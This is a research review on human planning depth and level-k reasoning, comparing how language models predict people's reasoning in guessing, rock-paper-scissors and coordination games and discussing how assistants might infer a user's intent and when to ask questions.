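Eight people also judged the players' goals in ten such mazes. In six of the mazes, the player took a detour or failed. The new observer's estimates correlated at 0.89 with the average human judgement, compared with 0.51 for the standard method. A quarter of the way through the gem mazes, the new observer ranked the right gem first in 74 per cent of cases, compared with 44 per cent for the standard method. By the three-quarter mark, the standard method was ahead by 80 per cent to 74, but that version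 of it had an unfair advantage because the researchers had let it see the players' routes in advance.

Most of these players were simulated, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also tested the observer on five real people. Three quarters of the way through, it picked the right gem out of three in 79 per cent of cases. In another game, where a person spelled a word with blocks, it picked the right word out of five in 73 per cent of cases.

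The observer in these tests assumed a fixed amount of planning. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, estimate the amount of planning together with the aim. In their example, a player who can reach either of two stars goes for the orange one. In another maze, the orange star is just as close but the route is harder to find, and she goes for the blue one. No fixed preference between the stars explains both choices if she always finds the best route. But if her planning is limited, she may want the orange star in both mazes and fail to find the way in the second. An assistant that understood this could show her the first turn toward the orange star instead of helping her reach the blue one.

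Jacob and colleagues tested the method on five simulated players, who looked between 1 and 20 moves ahead in a maze with five exits. It inferred each player's planning depth almost perfectly and predicted 44 per cent of their moves. A model that treated their mistakes as random noise predicted 20 per cent and couldn't tell the players apart. The remaining errors probably came from wrong estimates of how much the players valued each exit, so knowing how far ahead people plan isn't by itself enough to work out what they want.

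With real people, the gain in prediction was small. In chess, the method predicted 44.2 per cent of moves, against 43.8 for the best earlier approach. But its estimates of planning made sense, because they were higher for stronger players and for players who faced stronger opponents or had more time.

### How far ahead people look

How many moves ahead people plan depends heavily on the task. Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, measured this in a game where two players try to get four pieces in a row on a 4-by-9 board. They fitted a search model to each person's moves and counted the moves in the best line of play the model found, including the opponent's replies. For most people, the count was four to six.

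In the model, the first few of those moves are fairly definite and the later ones are vague, so the result doesn't mean that people plan all of them in detail. Players tended to report lower numbers, as did some earlier studies.

Planning depth also grew with practice, by about one move over five sessions among 30 players. Their playing strength rose by 90 points on the Elo scale used in chess. Van Opheusden and colleagues attribute 36 of those points to deeper planning and 46 to fewer oversights. They found the same increase in planning depth among 1,000 people who played the game on their phones. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* models newcomers to a game as searching less deeply than practised players.

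Other tasks give lower figures. In *Shorter planning depth and higher response noise during sequential decision-making*, older adults planned about 0.3 fewer steps ahead than younger ones, and nearly everyone planned further when the task allowed more actions in a row. An assistant therefore can't use a person's age, or a planning depth measured in another task, to tell how far ahead she planned her spreadsheet. Evidence from the task itself might work better. *Gaze dynamics prior to navigation support hierarchical planning* uses where people looked on a map before they set off to estimate how many goals ahead they had planned.

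Looking further ahead doesn't always help. When van Opheusden and colleagues limited players to 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move, those with more time planned further but played no better. Judging by the paper's model, they also overlooked more of what was on the board. So when a user's plan fails, she may have looked far enough ahead but missed something in front of her. An assistant that assumes she can't plan might take over the whole task when she only needed it to point out a file she had missed.

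## How deeply language models assume people reason

A language model plays a game at some depth of reasoning and assumes some depth in the people it plays with. It may also revise that assumption as it learns about a particular person. Researchers often measure one of these three things and draw conclusions about another, which explains much of the apparent conflict between their results.

A model that guesses 22 in the two-thirds guessing game, the level 2 choice, may assume that everyone else reasons at level 1. But it may also have picked up the number from a textbook, in which case we can't infer from the guess what it assumes about people. We also can't tell from one guess whether the model would change its guess after watching its opponents choose at random.

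How deeply a model assumes a user reasons matters more to her than how deeply the model itself can reason. A model that can follow ten steps of reasoning may still take her literally, or it may read a warning into an instruction she repeated out of habit.

### Five models against the students

Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025), in *Strategizing with AI*, gave five models 16 versions of the guessing game taken from older experiments with people. Each prompt stated the rules and described the opponents, and each model answered it 50 times without feedback. In one version, Nagel's two-thirds game, the students' guesses had averaged 36.7, and all five models guessed lower. The last column of the table shows one and a half times each model's guess, which is the average the model must expect from the students if its guess is a best response.

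| Model | Average guess | Average it would expect from the students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 22.2 | 33.4 |
| GPT-4o | 22.0 | 33.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.2 | 24.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.9 | 22.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.8 | 4.2 |

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, reports that models in this study guessed around 18 and humans guessed 37. The human figure is right, but the five models' guesses in this version average 15.6 and range from 3 to 22.

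According to HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists*, the models play "too smart" and lose because they expect people to be more logical than they are. This is misleading for the two GPT models. The winning number in Nagel's game was about 24.5, so a guess of 22 was a good one. A model that guessed 36.7, the students' average, would have expected them to average 55, which would have underestimated their reasoning. The university's description fits Claude, whose guess implies that the students reasoned about one step further than they did, and Llama, whose guess implies more than five extra steps.

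The results changed again when the prompts described other opponents. Some described people with low or high scores on the cognitive reflection test, which measures how well someone resists intuitive but wrong answers. Others described first-year economics students or the audience of a game theory conference.

| Average guess against | Low scorers | High scorers | First-year students | Conference audience |
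|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 23.9 | 19.4 | 23.7 | 21.6 |
| GPT-4o | 30.4 | 8.6 | 26.1 | 20.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 27.9 | 8.5 | 20.6 | 15.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.9 | 0.4 | 23.3 | 7.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 23.1 | 0.5 | 15.9 | 0.7 |
| Two thirds of the real people's average | | | 19.5 | 12.7 |

Every model guessed lower against the more sophisticated group, some by more than 20 points. But in seven of the ten cases where the table gives the best guess, the model's guess was too high. If these guesses were best responses to what the models expected others to guess, the models were underestimating how deeply people reason.

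All five models also got the difference between two groups of students backwards. They guessed higher against first-year economics students than against Nagel's students from various faculties, as if first-years would reason less deeply. The real first-years had guessed lower than Nagel's students, averaging 29.3. They took part in a different experiment, which the models had no way to take into account, so the gap may have little to do with their year or subject.

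It is unclear how much of this reflects beliefs about opponents, because each prompt also told the model that it belonged to the group and had the same skills, knowledge and intelligence. A guess of 28 against low scorers could be a prediction of what they will do or an imitation of one of them.

Small changes in wording also affected the guesses. When Alekseenko and colleagues rewrote the two-thirds prompt with synonyms, GPT-4o mini's average guess rose from 22.2 to 33.5, a difference of one full level in the level-k model. Gemini's fell from 14.9 to 7.5. The differences between groups of opponents mostly remained after the rewording, so they are better evidence than any single number.

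### Belief or memory

The two-thirds game appears in many textbooks, along with its equilibrium of 0. Teo's *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) argues that models retrieve the solutions to such well-known games instead of working them out. On this view, a model may guess low because its training text gives the answer as 0, not because it assumes that people reason deeply.

Some of Alekseenko and colleagues' results support this. In a game with only two players, the lower guess always wins. If the guesses are 20 and 40, for example, the average is 30 and the target is 20. A player who chooses 0 therefore can't lose, whatever she thinks of her opponent. None of the models' explanations included this point, and the models' average guesses against a first-year student ranged from 19 to 26. The models seem to have applied the familiar reasoning for larger groups without checking whether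 it fitted. People do this as well. In the original experiment, only 10 per cent of undergraduates chose 0.

The models' explanations suggest that some rely on memory more than others. Alekseenko and colleagues had GPT-4o classify these explanations. Llama 4 Maverick appealed to the equilibrium or to an endless chain of reasoning in 487 of its 800 answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 did so in only 16. Llama's guess of 3 is therefore weak evidence that it assumes students are expert reasoners.

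Changing the story doesn't settle the matter, because a model can recognise the same arithmetic in a new setting. In another version, contestants on a television show put stones into a pot, and whoever came closest to two thirds of the average won. Most models guessed much as before, while Llama's average guess fell to exactly 0 in 10 of the 16 scenarios.

Kim (2025) ran a better test in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* by changing only the opponents. Each of 28 models played the two-thirds game 50 times against each type of opponent: humans, other AI models and "AI models like you". The prompt didn't ask the model to imagine that it was one of the humans.

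Twenty-one models, three quarters of those tested, guessed clearly lower against other AI models than against humans. Their typical guess was 20 against humans and 0 against AI models. A model that only recited the equilibrium would guess 0 against everyone, as GPT-4.1 nano did. The full-sized GPT-4.1 usually guessed 0 against AI models but about 20 against humans, so something other than an inability to find the equilibrium led it to guess higher against people.

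A guess of 20 is a best response to an average of 30. An average of 30 is close to the first-years' real average and somewhat below that of Nagel's students, so these models predicted fairly accurately how people play. They may have learned this from the same textbooks, which report what people guess as well as what they should guess. Kim's results show that models predict limited reasoning from people in a famous game, but not what the same models would predict in a situation nobody has written about.

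Kim interprets the results as a sign of self-awareness, with models ranking themselves as the most rational players. A simpler explanation is that the models expect any AI system to know the answer. Adding "like you" did not change the typical guess, though it slightly lowered the average for most models.

### Older and smaller models

Unlike studies that find models playing more deeply than people, Lu (2025), in *Game-theory behaviour of large language models*, placed models between levels 0 and 1 in the guessing game, below the people in earlier experiments. In repeated play, the models' guesses moved towards 0, much as people's do. But the models played against one another, so the results show how deeply they play and are not direct evidence of how deeply they assume people reason.

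It also matches what others have found with older models. GPT-3.5 Turbo typically guessed 50 against every kind of opponent in Kim's experiment, and the two early models that Barak and Costa-Gomes used as opponents for their students chose 50 as well.

Within a single model family, size affects how a model plays. Alekseenko and colleagues tested older Llama models on Nagel's game. The average guess was 53 for the smallest model, with 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), 34 for one with 70 billion and 18 for one with 405 billion. The largest model also guessed differently depending on its opponents, choosing 32 against people with low reflection scores and 10 against people with high scores, while a model with 8 billion parameters guessed about 43 against both. So a larger model may play more deeply and also be more likely to expect shallow play from others.

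Comparing a model's guess with the average human guess can't separate these two changes. Scoring the model's guesses against real human play would help, because the best guess then depends on predicting people correctly. *BehaviorBench* (2026) does this with records of people playing the guessing game online, and notes that few earlier studies have done so.

### Expecting people to choose well

A model can also overestimate how rational people are when they aren't reasoning about anyone else. Suppose someone can take $50 or a 60 per cent chance of winning $100. The gamble is worth $60 on average, but many people would take the certain $50. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) asked models to predict people's choices in 9,831 problems like this one, which people had already answered.

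When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with always choosing the option worth more on average. People's actual choices correlated at only 0.48 with that rule, and at 0.61 with GPT-4o's predictions. Weaker models' predictions favored the higher-value option less strongly. Without step-by-step reasoning, the predictions were noisier, and GPT-4 Turbo sometimes seemed to ignore the probabilities. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o what monkeys would choose, its answers came closer to what people had chosen.

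In the second experiment, the models instead inferred preferences from choices. They saw pairs of choices between bundles of sweets and judged which choice showed a stronger liking for a particular sweet. For example, someone who takes one red sweet over a blue and a green one together probably likes red more than someone who takes a red sweet when there is no alternative. Liu and colleagues combined these judgements into a ranking of 47 choices. GPT-4o's ranking correlated with people's at 0.97, and at 0.87 when the bundles contained electric shocks instead of sweets.

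People's rankings closely matched a model that treats the chooser as rational apart from some noise. Earlier research by Faro and Rottenstreich also found that people expect others to weigh gambles more evenly than they do. A language model that overestimates how rational people are may therefore have learned a common human mistake. But Liu and colleagues didn't have people predict others' choices on the same gambles, so it isn't clear whether the models' mistake is larger or smaller than people's.

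They conclude that matching people's expectations of one another and matching people's behaviour are different aims. An assistant needs both. It should know what people usually infer so it can predict how a user's manager will take an email, and what people usually do so it can estimate how many of her colleagues will return a form by Friday.

None of this measures depth of reasoning, because a gamble has no other player to reason about. But an assistant may still mistake a poor choice for a preference, as it may with people who plan only a few moves ahead. Suppose a user has paid monthly for a service for three years, although the annual plan is cheaper. An assistant that assumes she chooses well may infer that she always expects to cancel soon, when in fact she never looked at the prices.

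Liu and colleagues tested models from 2024. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) tests newer reasoning models on gambles, but it studies the models' own choices. A model could choose consistently and still predict that people won't, so these results can't show whether newer models have a more realistic view of people.

### Adjusting to an opponent

The guessing-game studies only describe the opponents to the models, but in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) let models learn from an opponent's moves. They used Buergi and colleagues' version of rock-paper-scissors, with programs at levels 0 to 2 as opponents. For the models, they replaced the names of the three moves with the letters J, Q and Z, because language models favour some of the usual words.

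GPT-5 won more than people did against all three programs. As the programs reasoned more deeply, GPT-5's score improved, people's scores fell slightly, and a DeepSeek model's score fell steeply. Sohail and colleagues used the moves to estimate what level of reasoning each player assumed its opponent was using. GPT-5 adapted correctly to all three programs, while people and the DeepSeek model adapted clearly only to the simplest.

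The comparison favours GPT-5 in one respect. Each person played the three programs in succession, with three seconds per move, and had to notice when the opponent changed. Each run of GPT-5 started afresh and played only one program. The estimates of what players believed come from a statistical model and were inconclusive for almost half of the rounds, but GPT-5's higher scores don't depend on them.

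In the second game, a worker could work or shirk, and an employer could inspect or not. The models played the worker, and the employer was a program that took the worker's expectations into account. Payoffs ranged from 0 to 1 per round.

| Worker | Average payoff | Average payoff when asked to predict the employer first |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.55 | |
| GPT-5 | 0.53 | |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.37 | 0.56 |
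| DeepSeek | 0.36 | 0.50 |

Without prompting, the DeepSeek model shirked in almost 99 per cent of rounds, although the program could easily anticipate this. When asked to predict the employer's next move, it varied its choices, and the same prompt improved GPT-4.1 enough to match people. These models could apparently reason about an opponent but did so only when prompted, while GPT-5 did so without a prompt.

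Teo found much less adjustment. He tested six sizes of Qwen 2.5, an older model family, in the guessing game and a sharing game. In the sharing game, four players each receive 20 tokens per round for ten rounds. Every token a player puts into a common pot pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four, so the group gains but the giver loses. People usually start by giving about half their tokens and give less over time, but the models' contributions stayed flat or rose.

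The models gave more when the game had no fixed end, but they didn't give less in a round that the prompt identified as the last. Teo concludes that they choose a level of reasoning based on the general type of game and keep to it, with larger models choosing higher levels. The sharing game only weakly supports this claim. A selfish player should give nothing, regardless of what the others do, so a model that keeps giving may be generous or may have failed to identify the incentive, at any depth of reasoning. Model size also had no clear effect on first-round contributions.

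Together, these studies suggest that adjustment varies from model to model and has improved in at least some newer ones. They give no evidence of a single depth at which language models play.

### Choosing a depth and reasoning at it

*Mind Your Theory* divides theory of mind into two tasks. A reader must first decide how many layers of belief a situation calls for, if any, and then work out what each person believes. Getting the first task wrong may lead her to see a plan where there is none or miss one that exists. If she gets only the second wrong, she looks for the right kind of plan but reaches the wrong conclusion about it.

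Standard tests examine the second task. Most are based on a story in which Sally puts a ball somewhere and leaves, and Anne moves it while she is away. The question is where Sally will look for the ball or, in some harder versions, where Anne thinks Sally will look. Other harder versions add more characters and layers. Finding the answer may take some effort, but the question specifies how many layers to consider.

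To demonstrate this, *Mind Your Theory* took 100 questions from each of two difficult tests, HiToM and FANToM, and asked models only how many layers each question required. GPT-4o answered correctly for 92 per cent of the HiToM questions and 86 per cent of the FANToM ones, and step-by-step reasoning raised this to 100 and 92 per cent. It scored the same when it saw the questions without the stories. The hard part was keeping track of who believed what. An earlier study had put GPT-4's accuracy on the actual HiToM questions at 59 per cent.

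If a user writes "2025 only" three times, a test question about her might be, "What does the user want the assistant to realise about the 2024 folder?" The assistant can tell from the question that she repeated herself to make it realise something. In practice, it sees only the repetition and has to decide whether there is anything to realise.

A correct answer can also hide mistakes about depth. If the assistant renames the right files, it may have read her correctly or may have missed her warning and been lucky. *Mind Your Theory* recommends tests in which the model takes part in the interaction and sometimes doesn't need to think about beliefs at all. It adds that when people differ, there may be no single correct depth, so a model should give a range of possibilities with probabilities.

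*Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) comes close to separating the two tasks. It uses games in which each level of reasoning, up to 9 or 10, leads to a different choice. In its version of the money game, players ask for 50 to 70 and earn a bonus of 24 for asking for exactly 2 less than the other player. A level-0 player asks for 70, a level-1 player for 68, a level-2 player for 66, and so on. Because the numbers are new, a model can't just repeat the published answer.

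Four models (Gemma 4, Qwen 3.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek v4 Pro) played against opponents at reasoning levels 0 to 9. In one condition, the prompt described how deeply the opponent reasoned, so the model only had to work out the best response. In the other, the model first had to infer the level from 30 of the opponent's past choices. The table gives the range across the four models when those choices were consistent enough to reveal the level.

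| Game | Correct when told the level | Correct when shown past choices |
|---|---|---|
| Money game | 49–91% | 81–91% |
| Money game with five players in a ring | 41–87% | 55–66% |
| Auction in which losers also pay | 54–93% | 10–18% |
| Bargaining over a fixed sum | 49–88% | under 3% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 has the lowest figure in each row of the first column. It usually calculated each step correctly but stopped one short when the target was beyond level 4, which few people reach. The second column matters more for an assistant. In the money game, the models did well with only past choices to go on. In the auction, they rarely found the exact level but were usually within one step, and in the bargaining game they were nearly always far off. A model that can reason at a given depth may therefore fail to identify when that depth is needed, and success in one game doesn't guarantee success in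 another.

With level-0 opponents, the models correctly described from past choices what the opponent would do. They only needed to choose the best response to that, but they reasoned several steps further and chose as if the opponent had been reasoning about them. An assistant that made this mistake with a user who meant exactly what she said could describe her correctly and still act on a plan she never had.

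The models did better when their written reasoning mentioned what the opponent expected them to do. Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned this in only 6 per cent of cases, and was right in 40 per cent of those and 19 per cent of the rest. This doesn't prove that the extra thought caused the better results, since the models may have expressed it more often in easier cases.

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) also reports gaps between what models observe and what they believe about an opponent, and between those beliefs and what they do. The gaps remained when the researchers presented the games as a chief executive's business decisions. Researchers who ask a model how deeply it thinks a user reasons therefore also have to check whether it acts on its answer.

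### From games to requests

The effect of descriptions is the finding most likely to carry over to assistants. Companies often tell an assistant who its users are, and users describe themselves. If "game theory conference" lowers a model's guess, "our customers are experienced negotiators" may lead an assistant to look for tactics in a plain question. Mood could matter too. In a three-player version of the guessing game, Claude Sonnet 4 guessed 25 against angry people and 10 against calm ones. An assistant with the same tendency might underestimate how carefully an angry user chose her words.

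Asking a model to predict the other party's next move might also carry over to assistants. It could help an assistant notice that a user has asked for 20 slogans because she expects the first ten to be dull, but it could also encourage the assistant to invent plans the user doesn't have. Sohail and colleagues couldn't have detected that problem in their games, because the models always faced an opponent worth predicting.

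GPT-5's ability to adapt may depend on conditions that conversations lack. In rock-paper-scissors, it saw the opponent's move and the score after every round. Users rarely tell an assistant that it has read too much into a message, and may just rephrase it or give up. In Bila and colleagues' building game, where the players shared a goal, GPT-5.1 did not adapt its questions to the speaker. The models and tasks differed, but the result is a reason not to assume that a model that adapts in a contest will also adapt when cooperating.

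The levels themselves don't carry over to how users write requests to an assistant. A model's prediction that people will average 30 in the guessing game is an estimate of how they play against one another for a prize. None of these experiments measured whether models assume that a user thinks about the assistant when she types a request.

Researchers could measure it by collecting requests from people whose reasons they know. They could ask some people to repeat an instruction as a warning and find others who repeat themselves out of habit, then check what a model makes of each message. Suppose there are 100 messages of each kind, and three models read a warning into this many of them:

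| | Real warnings | Habitual repetitions | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 60 | 65% |
| Model B | 50 | 20 | 65% |
| Model C | 75 | 75 | 50% |

Model C assumes a good deal of depth and doesn't adjust to the writer. Models A and B adjust equally well, since each flags 30 more real warnings than habitual repetitions. They have the same overall accuracy, but A would ask 60 people about a folder that doesn't matter, while B would miss half of the real warnings.

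## Estimating a person's depth and knowing when to stop

An assistant can start with a guess about how deeply a user reasons and revise it as she acts, much as people do with a new opponent at rock-paper-scissors. This works well when people who reason at different depths act differently. Otherwise, the assistant can watch for a long time and learn nothing about her depth, and asking her may be quicker.

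### One predictor for each level

The usual method is to run a separate predictor for each level and, after each action, give more weight to the ones that predicted it.

The Hedge rule, a standard way of combining forecasts, turns this into arithmetic. Every predictor starts with a weight of 1. A correct prediction leaves the weight alone, and a wrong one multiplies it by e^(−η), where η is the learning rate. The assistant then divides each weight by the total, so that the shares add up to 1. With a learning rate of 1, every mistake cuts a predictor's weight to about 37 per cent of what it was. Suppose the three predictors have made 0, 2 and 3 mistakes:

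| Predictor | Mistakes | Weight | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.84 |
| Level 1 | 2 | e^(−2) = 0.135 | 0.11 |
| Level 2 | 3 | e^(−3) = 0.050 | 0.04 |

The learning rate amounts to an assumption about how consistent people are. With two possible actions, a rate of 1 gives the same shares as Bayes' rule does for someone who acts as her level predicts 73 per cent of the time, because odds of 0.73 to 0.27 are about e to 1. A lower rate suits people who act more carelessly, because one unexpected action then changes the shares only a little.

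The shares only compare the predictors with one another. If all three have been wrong ten times, each still has a third of the total, as it did at the start. So the assistant also needs to check how often its best predictor is right. If none predicts well, the user may not be reasoning about the assistant in steps at all.

A user may just be repeating what worked before. Keck, Sato and Cañal-Bruland (2026), in *Context shapes action understanding in social interactions*, had 76 people play 300 games of rock-paper-scissors each, face to face in pairs. Players won more often when they chose moves favoured by a model that learns only from wins and losses, and slightly less often when they chose moves favoured by a model of step-by-step reasoning. This shows which moves tended to win, not how the players were thinking, but it is a reason to add a predictor for habit. A user who pastes in last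 week's prompt because it worked would fit that predictor better than any level of reasoning.

### Agents that get in each other's way

In *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) used this method to help language-model agents work together. They first showed how agents with a fixed depth interact. Their orders 0, 1 and 2 match levels 0, 1 and 2 in this report.

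In the simplest task, two agents each choose A or B for 15 rounds. They get 5 points each if their choices differ and nothing if they match, so the most an agent can earn is 75. They can't talk, and each remembers only the other's last choice. Suppose both have just chosen A:

| Agent's order | What it expects the other to choose | What it chooses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A, as before | B |
| 1 | B | A |
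| 2 | A | B |

If an order-0 agent is paired with an order-1 agent, the order-0 agent switches, the order-1 agent stays, and they earn points from then on. Two order-0 agents both switch, then both switch back. Two order-1 agents each wait for the other to move. An order-2 agent behaves like an order-0 agent, so those two also fail together.

The experiments came out exactly this way, and the same pattern appeared in harder tasks. In one, two agents had to pass each other on a grid so narrow that one had to step aside. In another, based on the video game *Overcooked*, they cooked and delivered onion soup in a small symmetrical kitchen.

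| Task | Equal orders, or two apart | One order apart |
|---|---|---|
| A or B, remembering one round (points out of 75) | 0 | 75 |
| A or B, with a running count of the other's choices (points out of 75) | 0–22 | 75 |
| Narrow grid (steps, up to 30) | 30 | 7–8 |
| Kitchen (steps, up to 100) | 84–100 | 44–51 |

On the ladder of literal and teaching types, the assistant should reason one step further than the person. Reasoning one step less than the person works just as well in tasks where all that matters is that one agent gives way and the other doesn't.

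Mu and colleagues then built an adaptive agent that keeps a predictor for each of the three orders. One version always follows the predictor with the fewest mistakes. In the game with A and B, it scored 75 with partners at orders 0 and 2, and 70 with partners at order 1, so it lost only a single round while working out its partner's order. The other version uses the Hedge rule, picking each predictor with probability proportional to its share, and averaged between 70 and 73. In the kitchen, the first version took 44 to 52 steps and the second 46 to 58, close to well-matched pairs.

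Two copies of the first version scored 0 together. Each starts by treating the other as order 0, so both stay put. Each then concludes that the other must be at order 1, so both switch. Because they update their estimates at the same time, they keep colliding. Two copies of the Hedge version scored 68, because their random choices soon differ and break the pattern.

Something similar could happen when a user and an assistant adapt to each other. Suppose the assistant learns that the user repeats herself out of habit and starts to ignore the repetition. She notices and from then on repeats only what matters, so the assistant is now ignoring repetitions she means as warnings.

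The kitchen example also shows how rarely behaviour reveals depth. For the first four steps, the agents did not need to coordinate, so the adaptive agent learned nothing about its partner. At the fifth step, both headed for the pot. An order-0 partner tried to move into the same space, while an order-1 partner waited, which gave the adaptive agent its first evidence of its partner's depth.

These results somewhat overstate how well the method works, because the main partners were copies of the same language model, Llama 3.3, set up to reason at exactly the orders that the predictors covered. Mu and colleagues also tried two partners that weren't language models, a planning program and an agent trained by trial and error, but no human partners. In kitchen tests that mixed the different kinds of agent, the adaptive versions averaged 48 and 49 steps, compared with 56 to 65 for agents with a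 fixed order. But the trained agent, which had no predictors, also averaged 49.

Depth also mattered less when the agents had three options and chose more randomly. Mismatched pairs scored 41 to 66 points with one round of memory, and well-matched pairs scored 47 to 74. Mu and colleagues made both changes at once, so it isn't clear which one reduced the effect.

A user and an assistant can solve this more easily by talking. One message ("I'll take A") would settle the game at any depth, as would a standing rule about who goes first. The problem remains when they act at the same time without checking. For example, if both are editing a shared document and notice a duplicated paragraph, they might each delete a different copy and lose the paragraph, or each leave it to the other and keep both copies. They wouldn't have to guess if they had agreed that the assistant suggests deletions and the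 user makes them.

### Behaviour that fits two explanations

Watching someone for longer doesn't always help. In *Game Theory of Mind*, Yoshida, Dolan and Friston (2008) simulated a version of the Stag Hunt in which two hunters move along a row of 16 positions, with a rabbit near the start and a stag further on. An observer who compared the hunters' moves with those predicted for each depth of reasoning needed about 60 moves to identify a hunter's depth. The early moves helped little because they led towards both the rabbit and the stag. In another simulation, hunters who adjusted to each other worked out their partner's depth in about 20 moves.

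Beyond level 3, as counted here, each further level produced almost the same behaviour as the one before, so an observer could tell that a hunter was reasoning deeply but not at which level.

A more serious difficulty is that the same choices can be explained by how deeply a person reasons or by what they want. Yoshida and colleagues point out that a hunter who never thinks about the other hunter's reasoning will still go after the stag if he cares enough about the other's success. His choices can be identical to those of a selfish hunter who reasons several steps ahead. An observer who sees only the choices can therefore be wrong about both a hunter's depth and his aims and still have an explanation that fits.

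Changing the partner distinguishes the two hunters, because only the deep reasoner adjusts to whoever is hunting with him. Yoshida and colleagues had six people hunt alternately with a computer that tended to go for rabbits and one that chased the stag. A model in which players worked out their partner's strategy fitted much better than one in which they kept to a fixed strategy.

Assistants face the same ambiguity. Suppose a user ends every request with "explain each step". She may want to understand the answer. Or she may have no interest in the steps and believe that the assistant makes fewer mistakes when it writes them out. In the first case she is at level 0 and wants an explanation, and in the second she is thinking about how the assistant works and wants accuracy. She could type those words a hundred times without revealing which it is. Other things she does could tell the assistant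 more:

| What she does | If she wants to understand | If she wants accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Asks a follow-up question about the third step | Fairly likely | Unlikely |
| Asks for steps in a routine task she knows well | Unlikely | Likely |
| Learns that another program checks the answers | Still asks for steps | May stop asking |

Suppose both explanations are equally likely at first, and that she would ask about a step 40 per cent of the time if she wanted to understand and 5 per cent if she didn't. One follow-up question raises the probability that she wants to understand to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.05), or 89 per cent. If she asks nothing, it falls only to 39 per cent, so the assistant learns much less from her silence than from a question.

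The last row of the table describes the same kind of test Cen and colleagues ran with their music player. If a person's behaviour changes when only the observer's likely conclusion changes, the person must have been taking the observer into account.

Even these observations can only help the assistant choose between explanations it has already thought of. For example, the user may want the steps so that she can check the work herself. She would then both read them closely and care about accuracy, so the assistant would go back and forth between two wrong explanations.

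But the assistant doesn't always need to know her reason. If she asks for steps, it should write them either way. Her reason starts to matter when she asks for something that makes the two aims conflict, such as a reply short enough to read on her phone. Similarly, in the game with A and B, nobody needs to tell order 0 from order 2, because the best response to both is the same.

### When to ask

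When the reason does matter, the assistant can ask or wait for more evidence, but waiting can take a long time. Suppose a user is at one of two levels that predict opposite actions, and she does what her level predicts 73 per cent of the time. Starting from even odds, the Hedge rule with a learning rate of 1 reaches 95 per cent confidence in her true level once that level's correct predictions outnumber its wrong ones by three. This takes between six and seven informative actions on average, or about 65 messages if only one in ten is informative. Most users will have finished their task by then.

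A question takes a turn, so it is worth asking only if p × L is greater than c, where p is the chance that the assistant's best guess is wrong, L is the loss to the user from a wrong guess, and c is the loss to her from being asked. In the building game that Bila and colleagues designed, a wrong structure left the pair 20 points worse off than a right one and each question lost them 5 points, so asking was worthwhile whenever the chance of a mistake was above 25 per cent. This assumes that the answer always prevents the mistake. If answers prevented only 80 per cent of mistakes, the threshold would rise to 31 per cent.

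The rule also shows when a question is pointless. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the user who wrote "2025 only" three times was warning the assistant about the 2024 folder, and that damage to that folder would take an hour to repair. If the renaming script might follow a link into the 2024 folder, the expected loss is 12 minutes, so a question that takes her one minute is well worth asking. If the script can't touch the 2024 folder, no answer would change what the assistant does, so even if her wording seems odd, it should do the job without asking.

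The assistant can also lower L. If it first makes a backup that takes a minute to restore, the expected loss falls to 12 seconds, and the question is no longer worth her time. But some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone, so the assistant should ask more readily before sending an email than before drafting one.

The assistant's choice of question also matters. If it asks "Why did you say that three times?", she may explain her reasoning, but Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker found that people's stated expectations don't always match how they act. If it asks about her aim, such as "Does anything in the 2024 folder need to stay as it is?", it can act on her answer without knowing how deeply she was thinking.

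The models that Bila and colleagues tested didn't adapt their questions to the speaker. An assistant could do so without a theory of the user's mind. If it tracked how often its guesses about her turned out wrong, it could estimate p for her and ask more or fewer questions accordingly.

### Where extra depth stops paying

Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014), in *Theory of Mind*, asked why evolution hasn't made people deeper reasoners. They simulated players, from level 1 to level 5, who learn about each other over hundreds of rounds. The level-1 players are the same kind that people faced in the researchers' hide-and-seek experiment. Players at level 3 and above also have to work out which of the lower levels they are facing.

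In hide-and-seek, the player who reasoned more deeply always had the advantage, but that advantage shrank as the gap in depth widened. A very deep player has more to estimate about a simple opponent, so it predicts that opponent less precisely. A level-5 player therefore gains less against a level-1 opponent than a level-2 player does.

The results for cooperation were different. Devaine and colleagues used a game in which two players want to make the same choice but disagree about which one, like friends who want to spend an evening together when one prefers a film and the other a concert. Two level-1 players failed to coordinate, and so did two level-2 players. All other pairs did well, and going beyond level 3 brought no further benefit. Level-2 players with deeper partners did best, which shows that a shallow player can benefit from her partner's depth in cooperation, though she would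 be exploited in competition.

Two level-3 players succeed even though neither can recognise the other's true level, since each assumes that the other reasons less deeply than it does. Over time, one comes to believe that its partner is at level 1, and the other that its partner is at level 2. These mistaken beliefs are compatible, and the players behave like a pair with different depths.

Devaine and colleagues then let successful types spread through a population. The deepest reasoners took over under pure competition, but only levels 2 and 3 survived under pure cooperation. The simulation put no penalty on deeper reasoning, so the physical demands of a bigger brain can't explain the limit.

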